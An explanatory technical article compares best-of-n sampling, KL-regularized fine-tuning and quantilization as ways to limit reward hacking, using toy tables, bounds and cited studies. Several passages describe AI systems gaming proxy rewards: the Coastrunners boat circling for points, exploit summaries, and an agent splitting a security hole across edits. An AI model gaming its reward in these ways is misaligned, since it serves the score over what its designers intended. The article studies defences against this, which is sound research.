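# Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized fine-tuning as practical mild optimizers

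## What are best-of-n sampling, KL-regularized fine-tuning and quantilization?

Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized fine-tuning are two common ways to improve a language model's outputs when the only available measure of quality is imperfect. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. KL-regularized fine-tuning trains the model further to produce higher-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Quantilization, an idea from AI safety theory, ranks the actions that some trusted source might take and picks one at random from the top part of the ranking. All three are mild optimizers, meaning they improve on ordinary behaviour without searching for the most extreme action their objective allows.

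Mild optimization is desirable because optimizing a score too strongly can lead to behavior that the score was not intended to reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. It got its highest score by going round in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, without completing the race.

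### Outputs, scores and a toy example

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt the model defines a distribution over complete outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 10^112 different continuations of 24 tokens. The model before any selection or further training is called the base policy, and its distribution represents ordinary behaviour.

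To rank outputs, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on human comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained a network to give each summary a number r, with this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

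The term inside the logarithm is the reward model's predicted probability that a person would choose the summary they did choose. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption as the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which this probability depends only on the difference between the two summaries' scores. A summary that scores one point higher than the other has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores half a point higher has a 62% chance.

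This score is a proxy reward, while the true reward is whatever the designers want. The two differ for more than one reason. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a reward model has limited capacity and learns from a fairly small set of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries. Theirs was also biased toward longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

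The labels can also differ from what the designers intended. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers that copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written references. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Even a model that predicted the labelers' preferences perfectly would still have been a proxy for what the designers wanted.

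To compare the methods, suppose the base policy can produce only ten summaries of a post, A to J. The proxy reward equals the true reward for A to I. Summary J is an exploit, an output with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. It might be a long, confident account of things the post never mentioned.

| Summary | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
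| B | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| E | 0.12 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| G | 0.08 | 3 | 3 |
| H | 0.06 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| I | 0.03 | 4 | 4 |
| J (exploit) | 0.01 | 5 | −5 |

Without optimization, the base policy averages a true reward of 1.51 and produces the exploit, J, in 1% of outputs. A maximizer of the proxy always produces J, so its true reward is −5.

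### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs independently from the base policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest scorer. It doesn't retrain the language model, so the extra computation comes at inference, when the model generates n outputs for each one returned. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) call the method rejection sampling in *WebGPT*. Other authors use that name for a different procedure, which discards unacceptable outputs and resamples until it gets an acceptable one.

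The resulting distribution depends on the rewards only through their ranking. The winner of n draws has rank k or lower only if every draw does, which happens with probability F(k)^n, where F(k) is the base probability that a single draw has rank k or lower. In the toy example with n = 4, the most likely winner is G, at 20%. The exploit wins whenever it is among the four draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%. The average true reward rises from 1.51 to 2.44.

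An output's density ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. For the exploit, this ratio is 3.9. The safety of these methods depends largely on how large the ratio can get for unwanted outputs.

### KL divergence and the KL penalty

The second method needs a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new policy π from a base policy π₀ is

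KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

summed over all outputs y. It is the average log density ratio, taken over what the new policy produces, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a prompt with two possible answers, to which the base policy replies "no" 99% of the time and "yes" 1% of the time. A new policy that replies "yes" 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99), or 0.14 nats. At 50% "yes" the divergence is 1.61 nats, and at 100% it is ln 100, or 4.61.

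The order of the two distributions matters. Measured from the base policy's side instead, the divergence in the 10% case is 0.07 nats. Fine-tuning normally measures it from the new model's side. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this direction gives a large penalty when the new model puts substantial probability on outputs to which the reference model gives low probability. The penalty would be infinite if the new model could produce an output that the base policy never could.

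KL-regularized fine-tuning then looks for the policy that maximizes

(expected proxy reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The coefficient β is the number of points of proxy reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence. The search uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, each output receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in the same form and notes that implementations usually apply the reward model's score once, at the end of the output, and spread the KL penalty over the tokens.

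The objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β. Now let Z be the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. The quantity to minimize becomes KL(π‖π*) − ln Z, where

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. To get π*, we multiply each output's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

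In the toy example with β = 1, each extra point of proxy reward multiplies an output's relative weight by about 2.7. Summary A keeps its weight of 0.10. Summary I goes from 0.03 to 0.03 × e^4 = 1.64, and the exploit from 0.01 to 0.01 × e^5 = 1.48. All ten weights sum to 10.38, so the exploit gets 14% of the probability, and the average true reward is 1.68, barely above the base policy's. A larger β helps. At β = 2, the exploit gets 4.6% and the average true reward is 1.87. At β = 0.5, the exploit gets 51% and the average falls to −0.83. This last case is a small example of overoptimization, where more proxy reward brings less true reward.

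Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the posterior, which describes what one should expect good outputs to look like given ordinary outputs and the reward model's scores. Fine-tuning then approximates that posterior with a neural network, which statisticians call variational inference.

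This reading is useful in practice because it separates two failures that look alike from outside. The target distribution can be wrong because the reward is wrong, or training can fall short of a good target. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing settings for an experiment, most obviously β.

The second failure is common enough to keep in mind when reading theorems about π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy for a small model and a known reward by sampling many continuations and reweighting them with the formula. After two million training episodes, their fine-tuned policy was still well short of the optimum at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

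### Where the two methods came from

The KL penalty predates its use against faulty reward models. Ziegler and colleagues credit it to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who used it in 2017 and then, for dialogue agents, in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model was valid and to preserve some randomness in the outputs. In the tasks where the model continued a passage in a given style, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

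A year later, Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the same penalty term in their summarization work: deterring the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and keeping it close to the summaries used to train the reward model. Korbak and colleagues treat the first purpose as more basic. Without a penalty, reward maximization puts all probability on the top-scoring output (or on several, if they tie), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Lambert describes the penalty as part of most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026, but its popularity is weak evidence that it handles exploits well, because it would be useful even if there were no exploits.

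The same line of work also used best-of-n as a simpler alternative to KL-regularized fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare how summary quality changed as they optimized harder against different metrics. Nakano and colleagues made it central to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-based web browser. They sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both methods optimized against the same reward model, but the comparison was not quite equal because best-of-64 used far more computation per answer and could visit many more websites before returning one. Combining the two methods brought no significant further gain.

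### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. She was addressing the problem of an agent that maximizes expected utility when its utility function leaves out things its operators care about, and did not have language models in mind. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A more capable system can find more such shortcuts, and its operators cannot list them all in advance.

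Her design takes a base distribution over actions, for example one weighted by how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. For a finite list, Carey specifies that each action, going down from the top of the ranking, gets its base probability divided by q until the probabilities add up to 1, with the action on the boundary getting only what is left over. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution exactly. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions in the base distribution.

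In the toy example with q = 0.25, the top quarter contains J, I, H and G, which have a combined base probability of 0.18, plus 0.07 of F's 0.10. Dividing these probabilities by 0.25 gives the exploit a probability of 4%, four times its base probability. Quantilization never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/q, and Taylor's guarantee on expected cost depends on this limit.

Taylor also wanted to repair an older idea, the satisficer, which is an agent that accepts anything above some threshold of expected utility. A standard objection is that building a maximizer may be an excellent way to clear the threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this problem if handing the task to a maximizer is a bizarre action under the base distribution. This condition is important because a quantilizer has no separate way to identify dangerous actions, and avoids them only to the extent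 that the base distribution makes them unlikely.

### The four rules on the same ten summaries

Here is how often each rule picks each summary, in percent, with the averages that result.

| | Base policy | Maximizer | Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | Best-of-4 | KL-regularized, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| D | 15 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
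| E | 12 | 0 | 0 | 13.9 | 8.5 |
| F | 10 | 0 | 28 | 18.3 | 11.7 |
| G | 8 | 0 | 32 | 20.4 | 15.5 |
| H | 6 | 0 | 24 | 19.3 | 19.1 |
| I | 3 | 0 | 12 | 11.1 | 15.8 |
| J (exploit) | 1 | 100 | 4 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| Average proxy reward | 1.61 | 5.00 | 3.18 | 2.84 | 3.10 |
| Average true reward | 1.51 | −5.00 | 2.78 | 2.44 | 1.68 |
| KL from base, in nats | 0 | 4.61 | 1.29 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The order of the methods in the true-reward row depends on the invented numbers, so it isn't a general ranking. Mild selection limits how often a bad output appears but not how bad it is, so the averages still depend on the exploit's true reward. If that reward were −50, the quantilizer would average 0.98 and best-of-4 would average 0.67, both below the base policy's 1.06.

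A second change to the table, raising only the exploit's proxy reward from 5 to 8, shows a deeper difference between the methods. The quantilizer and best-of-4 behave exactly as before, because they use only the order of the scores and the exploit, J, already ranked first. The KL-regularized policy uses the size of the scores, so at the same β its probability of producing the exploit rises from 14% to 77%.

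## How closely do the two methods match a quantilizer?

Quantilization and best-of-n both limit every output's density ratio to a fixed maximum, however high the output scores. KL-regularized fine-tuning has such a maximum only if the scores are bounded, and even then the maximum can be very high.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Suppose each output y has a hidden cost c(y), which is zero or positive and which the proxy reward leaves out. It might be the harm done by a false claim that the reward model misses. A q-quantilizer Q gives every output at most 1/q times its base probability, so

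E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y) · c(y).

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. In MIRI's example, choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designers don't need to know what the cost is.

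In the toy example, the exploit has a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −5, so its hidden cost is 10. The base policy produces it 1% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 can raise that at most fourfold, to 0.4. Its average proxy reward was 3.18, which guarantees a true reward of at least 2.78, and its true reward was exactly that. The bound is tight here because the exploit accounts for all of the cost and is in the top quarter of outputs.

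Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more proxy reward under the same constraint. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists her September 2015 post on this result, "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint."

1. Suppose a policy gives some output more than 1/q times its base probability. Then a cost function that is zero everywhere except at that output rises more than 1/q-fold. So a policy keeps every possible cost within the bound only if it keeps every density ratio at or below 1/q.
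2. Under that ceiling, the way to get the most proxy reward is to give the best output as much probability as the ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This procedure is quantilization.

The theorem assumes that the hidden part of the reward is purely a cost. Its guarantee is weak unless the base policy's expected cost is also small. Quantilization is the best choice only if the designers know nothing else about the cost. If they knew which outputs were exploits, they could remove those outputs.

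Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that if observed reward can differ from true reward in any way, every agent's worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best achievable true reward) is at least half that of the worst agent. Quantilization avoids this result only because it assumes that the base policy seldom does harmful things.

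### When the guarantee is worth having

A smaller q raises the average proxy reward but weakens the bound on hidden cost. The guaranteed true reward is the average proxy reward of the top fraction q, minus k/q, where k is the base policy's expected hidden cost. In the toy example, this guarantee is 1.51 at q = 1, rises to 2.89 at q = 0.18, then falls to 2.10 at q = 0.05 and −5 at q = 0.01. If the exploit's true reward were −50, k would be 0.55 and the best q would be 0.55, with a guarantee of 1.43.

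In 2019, Carey worked out how the choice changes when the hidden part of the reward has a different form. If the designers know that no hidden cost can exceed some limit, a maximizer is also guaranteed a true reward of at least its top proxy reward minus that limit. With a limit of 1 point in the toy example, always choosing the top scorer would guarantee a true reward of at least 4, which is more than any milder rule can guarantee.

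Safety is harder to guarantee when hidden effects can be very good as well as very bad. Suppose 1% of the base policy's outputs have a hidden effect of −100 and another 1% have a hidden effect of +100. The base policy's average hidden effect is zero, so it looks safe. A 0.1-quantilizer might keep all of the harmful outputs and none of the beneficial ones, which would make its average hidden effect −10. If effects of both signs can be arbitrarily large, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee.

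For real tasks, Carey's conditions amount to four requirements. First, performing somewhat better than the demonstrator must be enough. Second, the demonstrator must have put everything important into either the reward function or the demonstrations. Third, the quantilizer must not reduce the frequency of large unseen benefits. Fourth, the proxy reward must rise steeply enough to make leaving the base distribution worthwhile. Carey thought it an open question whether many valuable tasks meet them. Ordinary language-model use probably meets the first and fourth fairly often, since best-of-n produces visible gains at small n, but the second and third are much harder to check.

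### Best-of-n has a ceiling of n

To compare the methods we need a common scale for scores. An output's score quantile u is the share of base-policy outputs that score lower than it does. If ties are negligible, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy. By the earlier argument about ranks, the winner of n draws has a quantile below u with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's density:

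n · u^(n−1).

The base density is 1 everywhere on this scale, so the same expression also gives the density ratio. For best-of-10, the ratio is 0.02 at the median, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 10 at the top. The ratio for a 0.1-quantilizer has the same maximum, but it is zero up to the 90th percentile and 10 everywhere above it.

Even when outputs tie, best-of-n makes none of them more than n times as likely as under the base distribution, because an output can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore satisfies the quantilizer's inequality with n in place of 1/q, so any non-negative hidden cost is at most n times as high in expectation as under the base distribution. Best-of-n gets less proxy reward than a 1/n-quantilizer, which has the same bound, because its density ratio approaches n only for outputs with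 the highest proxy reward.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(n · u^(n−1)) over winners. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

Many papers have used this formula as if it were exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n converges on the better answer and the divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula increases without limit. If no output has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the formula is accurate when every answer is very unlikely and n is modest. In the toy example, the true divergence for best-of-4 was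 0.62 nats, and the formula gives 0.64. The paper also found the formula loose, even at n of about 20, for prompts where one answer dominates, such as "What is the capital of France?"

Another of their examples is more relevant to safety. The model has five possible outputs, and the one with the highest reward has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The KL divergence levels off at about 1.4 nats and climbs again only when n is large enough for the draws to include the rare output. At n = 1,000 the divergence is only 1.8 nats, compared with 5.9 from the formula, but the rare output is selected 9.5% of the time, a density ratio of 952. If that output were an exploit, the density ratio's upper bound of n would have been a much better warning than the measured divergence.

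### What a KL penalty guarantees

Under the optimal KL-regularized policy, the density ratio is exp(r/β)/Z. This ratio grows exponentially with the reward, so it is unbounded if the reward is unbounded.

If proxy rewards under the base policy are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 0.5, the optimal policy's rewards are also normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the KL divergence is exactly 2 nats. An output with reward r becomes exp(2r − 2) times as likely, which is 403 times at r = 4 and 2,981 times at r = 5. About 3 in 100,000 of the base policy's outputs score above 4, compared with 2.3% of the optimal policy's. Best-of-19 has the same divergence to two decimal places, but only 0.06% of its outputs score above 4.

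If rewards are bounded, the ratio is at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β), because Z can't be smaller than exp(r_min/β). For scores that span 5 points, this limit is about 148 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.5, so it is rarely a useful safety bound.

A limit on the KL divergence still guarantees something. The earlier derivation of the optimal policy works for any function in place of the reward, including the hidden cost. With c in that place, the most that any policy can achieve for E_π[c] − β · KL(π‖π₀) is β · ln Z, where Z is now the base policy's average of exp(c/β). Rearranging gives, for every policy π and every β > 0,

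E_π[c] ≤ β · KL(π‖π₀) + β · ln E_π₀[exp(c/β)].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Here β is unrelated to the training coefficient, and we can choose whichever value gives the tightest bound.

The last term is an average of an exponential, so the inequality is useful only when extreme costs are exponentially rare under the base policy. If costs are heavy-tailed, meaning their probability falls off more slowly than any exponential, the term is infinite for every β. This is why Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify heavy-tailed error as the case where KL regularization fails. The bounds for quantilization and best-of-n require only a finite average cost.

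Even for bounded costs, the guarantee can be weak. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the base policy's outputs is a disaster with a cost of 1, and every other output has a cost of 0. A 0.1-quantilizer produces a disaster at most 1% of the time, and best-of-19 at most 1.9%. A policy with a KL divergence of 2 nats from the base policy can produce one up to 39% of the time. Fine-tuning would reach that figure only if the proxy reward strongly favoured the disasters, but the quantilizer's 1% limit holds even then.

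### The three methods at equal strength

Suppose we want a policy whose average score quantile is 0.95. An output's quantile u is the probability that its proxy reward beats that of a random base-policy output, so this policy has a 95% win rate against the base policy. A q-quantilizer has an average quantile of 1 − q/2, so it needs q = 0.1. Best-of-n has an average quantile of n/(n+1), so it needs n = 19. The policy that reaches 0.95 with the least KL divergence from the base policy multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(20u). This is the same kind of exponential tilt as in KL-regularized fine-tuning, but with the quantile as the reward.

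| Rule | Average score quantile | Largest density ratio | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.95 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Best-of-19 | 0.95 | 19 | 2.00 |
| KL-optimal tilt of the quantile | 0.95 | 20 | 2.00 |

The best rule depends on what the designers want to limit. If they limit the density ratio, and therefore how much an unknown cost can grow in the worst case, the quantilizer is optimal. With the ratio capped at 19, it would reach an average quantile of 0.974, compared with 0.95 for best-of-19. If they limit the KL divergence, the optimal rule is an exponential tilt of the quantile to maximize win rate, or of the raw reward to maximize average reward. Best-of-n is not exactly optimal under either limit, but it comes very close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence.

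Whether the tilt uses raw reward or its quantile matters a good deal for safety. In the normal example, the average proxy reward is 1.75 for the 0.1-quantilizer, 1.84 for best-of-19 and 2.00 for the raw-reward tilt. The raw-reward tilt scores higher because it favours outputs with extreme scores, which also removes the upper bound on the density ratio.

A language model can also quantilize directly through rewind-and-repeat, which draws outputs until one reaches a score threshold. If a share w of base outputs meets the threshold, each of those becomes 1/w times likelier and all the others become impossible, so the method is a quantilizer with q = w. It takes 1/w draws on average, and its KL divergence is ln(1/w). Beirami and colleagues rank it below best-of-n for win rate at a given divergence but above it for reward at a given amount of computation. It looks better still to someone worried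 about unknown costs, because a 0.95 win rate takes 10 draws on average instead of 19, with about half the ceiling on how much likelier any output can become.

It has a practical weakness because the share w depends on the prompt. One output in ten might meet a fixed threshold on an easy prompt, but only one in a thousand on a hard one, which would raise the ceiling from 10 to 1,000. Keeping q constant requires estimating the threshold separately for each prompt, whereas best-of-n has a ceiling of n on every prompt without any estimation.

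### Near-optimality and distillation

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the tilt of the quantile and compares its win rate with that of best-of-n at equal KL divergence. The two win rates differ most at n = 2, by less than 1 percentage point. The derivation treats scores as continuous, which is reasonable when no single response has a large share of the probability.

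Early work on average reward relied on simplifying assumptions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, for models with independent tokens, best-of-n comes close to the KL-constrained optimum as outputs get longer. The number of samples has to grow exponentially with length, so at a KL of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token output would take about 22,000 samples. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) connects the two methods for models whose tokens depend on earlier ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the exact trade-off between average reward and KL without such structural assumptions, and best-of-n stayed close to the optimum throughout its experiments.

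Two policies can be close on this trade-off and still behave differently. Beirami and colleagues found that, in a model with three possible outputs, best-of-n and the optimal tilt had nearly the same win rate at each divergence, although their output distributions could be very different. All of these results also concern the reward that the method optimizes, so we can't tell from them how well either policy does on the true reward when the proxy is wrong.

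Several groups have tried to avoid the extra computation of best-of-n by training a model to imitate it, a process called distillation. Gui and colleagues sampled up to eight responses per prompt and trained on both the best and the worst. One part of their loss raises the probability of the best response, and the other pushes the gap between the two responses' log density ratios toward its exact value under best-of-n, which is (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), or 18.2 for n = 8. Training on the best responses alone barely improved the model. When they trained on the gap alone, the model could lower the probability of both responses, and the freed probability tended to go to very long responses.

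The combined method, BoNBoN, was tested on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Versions of two standard methods that train directly on preference pairs had to change the model much more to reach a similar win rate, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect these changes in length well. The experiment can't show how BoNBoN handles exploits because the reward model that ranked the training responses also served as the ground truth.

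Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, found a more direct link between the two methods. Apart from a small correction for ties, best-of-n is the exact solution of a KL-regularized problem in which the reward is ln u and β is 1/(n−1), because exp((n−1) · ln u) equals u^(n−1), the best-of-n weighting. The logarithm is steep near zero and almost flat near 1, so this reward penalizes bad outputs heavily and gives little extra for moving from good to extreme. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes ln u more robust to faulty rewards than the raw score.

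One way to train a model to imitate best-of-n sampling is to estimate each output's reward quantile by comparing it with a handful of samples for the same prompt, then train the model toward the best-of-n distribution. That distribution makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, but the trained network may not keep to this limit. It can have a small KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution and still make some rare output far more than n times as likely as the base model does.

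The method can also repeat the process from a recent version of the model. Applying best-of-n to a best-of-n policy is the same as applying best-of-n² to the original, so ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody has to choose n in advance. But this weakens the cost bound, because the bound doubles with each round of best-of-2 and training has no natural stopping point.

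### Repeated decisions

The same multiplication happens when a system makes many choices in a row. Suppose a coding agent makes two edits, and under the base policy each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing half of a security hole. Either half is harmless alone, so the base policy creates the hole once in a million runs. If the agent uses best-of-10 separately for each edit, each half becomes up to 10 times as likely and the hole up to 100 times as likely. If it instead draws ten complete pairs of edits and picks the best pair, the hole becomes at most 10 times as likely.

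When best-of-n is applied to k separate choices, the ceiling on the density ratio is n^k, while the bound on KL divergence is only k times the bound for one choice. Beirami and colleagues note that blockwise best-of-n, which picks a winner after each stretch of text, generally matches the reward and KL of ordinary best-of-n while using a tenth as many samples. Ten blocks of best-of-4 have the same KL bound as best-of-1,575 on whole outputs, 6.4 nats, but the ceiling on their density ratio is about a million, compared with 1,575.

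MIRI mentions repeated games as a weakness of ordinary quantilizers. Taylor gives the example of a system that decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, with a base policy that does each half the time. No single decision can become more than twice as likely. But if another computer records a million of these decisions as ones and zeros and runs them as a program, they could form a dangerous program that the base policy would essentially never have produced.

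If the total harm is the sum of harms from unrelated prompts, the n-fold bound still holds, because it applies to each term of the sum. This is roughly true of a chatbot that answers separate questions, but not of an agent that works on one codebase for hours. For such agents, selecting among whole plans or whole attempts is safer. However, it needs far more computation for the same gain in proxy reward, which gives designers a reason to select step by step.

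Everitt and colleagues analyze a multi-step setting and assume instead that only a limited number of the environment's states can have corrupt rewards. They find that an agent based on quantilization may be more robust when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. For instance, if at most 10 of 1,000 high-scoring states are corrupt, an agent that settles in one of the 1,000 at random ends up in a corrupt state no more than 1% of the time. Their simplest version assumes the agent can stay in any state indefinitely, which they acknowledge is seldom possible outside toy problems.

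### Is a KL penalty a form of quantilization?

Some people in online AI safety discussions argue that a KL penalty is a more elegant form of quantilization. Both start from a distribution that people consider reasonably safe and optimize it by a limited amount. On this view, developers arrived at quantilization by accident when they added the penalty to prevent garbled text, and they might drop the penalty just as casually. If developers train in stages and measure the penalty from the previous stage's model, the total distance from the original model can also keep growing.

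Others reply that the important part of Taylor's work was the optimality theorem, not the idea of staying near a safe policy. The theorem shows that if all you know is that the base policy's expected cost is small, no rule gives more reward than a quantilizer for the same worst-case cost. KL-regularized fine-tuning is optimal for a different constraint, and actual training often falls short even of that optimum.

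The second view better describes what a KL penalty can be trusted to do. A KL penalty and a quantilizer have similar purposes, but the quantilizer's cost bound comes entirely from its ceiling on density ratios, and a KL penalty on raw rewards doesn't impose one. Best-of-n does, so it is closer to a quantilizer even though it has no explicit penalty. The optimal KL-regularized policy has a comparable ceiling if the reward is the score quantile instead of the raw score. With β = 0.05, this policy is the tilt in the table above, and no output becomes more than 20 times likelier.

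## How much quality and how much risk does each further sample add?

Under best-of-n sampling, each further draw adds less quality than the one before, while the risk of returning an exploit grows in proportion to n at first. The simplest case is an exploit that scores higher than every legitimate output. It can be a single output or a family of outputs, such as all the programs that pass a test suite using the same trick. Its total probability under the base policy is e.

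### The chance of returning the exploit

As in the toy example, best-of-n returns the exploit whenever it is among the n draws, so

P(exploit) = 1 − (1 − e)^n.

While n is far below 1/e, this risk is very nearly n · e, so doubling the samples roughly doubles it. The risk reaches about 63% at n = 1/e, then levels off toward 100%.

A q-quantilizer returns an exploit with probability min(1, e/q). When this risk is small, it matches the risk from best-of-n with n = 1/q. But when q ≤ e, the top q fraction contains only exploits, so the quantilizer always returns one.

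For the optimal KL-regularized policy it is easier to work with odds, meaning the probability of the exploit divided by the probability of everything else:

odds = e/(1 − e) · exp(gap/β).

The gap is the exploit's proxy reward minus β · ln E[exp(r/β)], an average of the honest outputs' rewards that gives more weight to higher rewards. In the toy example with β = 1, this average is 2.2 and the exploit scores 5, so the gap is 2.8. This multiplies the odds of sampling the exploit by e^2.8, or about 16.5, raising them from 1:99 to about 1:6, which is the 14% in the earlier table.

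The next table gives the point at which each method returns the exploit half the time.

| | e = 1 in 100 | e = 1 in 10,000 | e = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: number of samples | 69 | 6,900 | 693,000 |
| Quantilizer: top fraction q | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| KL-regularized policy: gap/β | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| KL divergence of best-of-n at that point, in nats | 3.2 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
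| Least KL divergence that allows it, in nats | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

If the exploit becomes 100 times rarer, best-of-n can use 100 times as many samples for the same risk. Rarity protects the KL-regularized policy much less. At β = 0.5, an exploit that is 100 times rarer is just as likely as before if its proxy reward is only 2.3 points higher.

The KL-regularized policy also switches to the exploit more suddenly than best-of-n does. Suppose every honest output scores 0, the exploit scores 5, and e is one in a million. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy returns the exploit 2% of the time, and at β = 0.3 it does so 95% of the time. Best-of-n would need about 130 times as many samples for the same increase, from 22,000 to 2.9 million. A developer who raises n in steps therefore has more chances to notice the exploit than one who lowers β in steps.

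### Why equal KL does not mean equal risk

The last row of the table describes a policy that spends its KL divergence only on the exploit. It raises the exploit's probability from e to p and scales all honest outputs down by the same factor. Its divergence has just two terms,

KL = p · ln(p/e) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)),

and no policy can return the exploit with probability p for less, because any reshuffling of the honest outputs would add to the total. Best-of-n does reshuffle them. When it fails to draw the exploit, it returns the best honest output it found, and that improvement costs KL too. At the halfway point it has used almost exactly twice the minimum for every e in the table.

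KL divergence alone doesn't determine how often a policy returns the exploit. Suppose the limit is 10 nats and e is one in a million. Best-of-60,000 has a divergence of 10 nats and returns the exploit 6% of the time. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 1 in 22,000 and returns it 2.2% of the time. Another policy within the limit returns it 76% of the time, and yet another never returns it, because it uses all 10 nats to choose among honest outputs.

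Making the exploit rarer widens the difference. If one in a billion samples is an exploit, best-of-60,000 returns one only 0.006% of the time, while the worst policy at 10 nats still does so 52% of the time. This is because the KL divergence needed to return an exploit at a given rate grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity.

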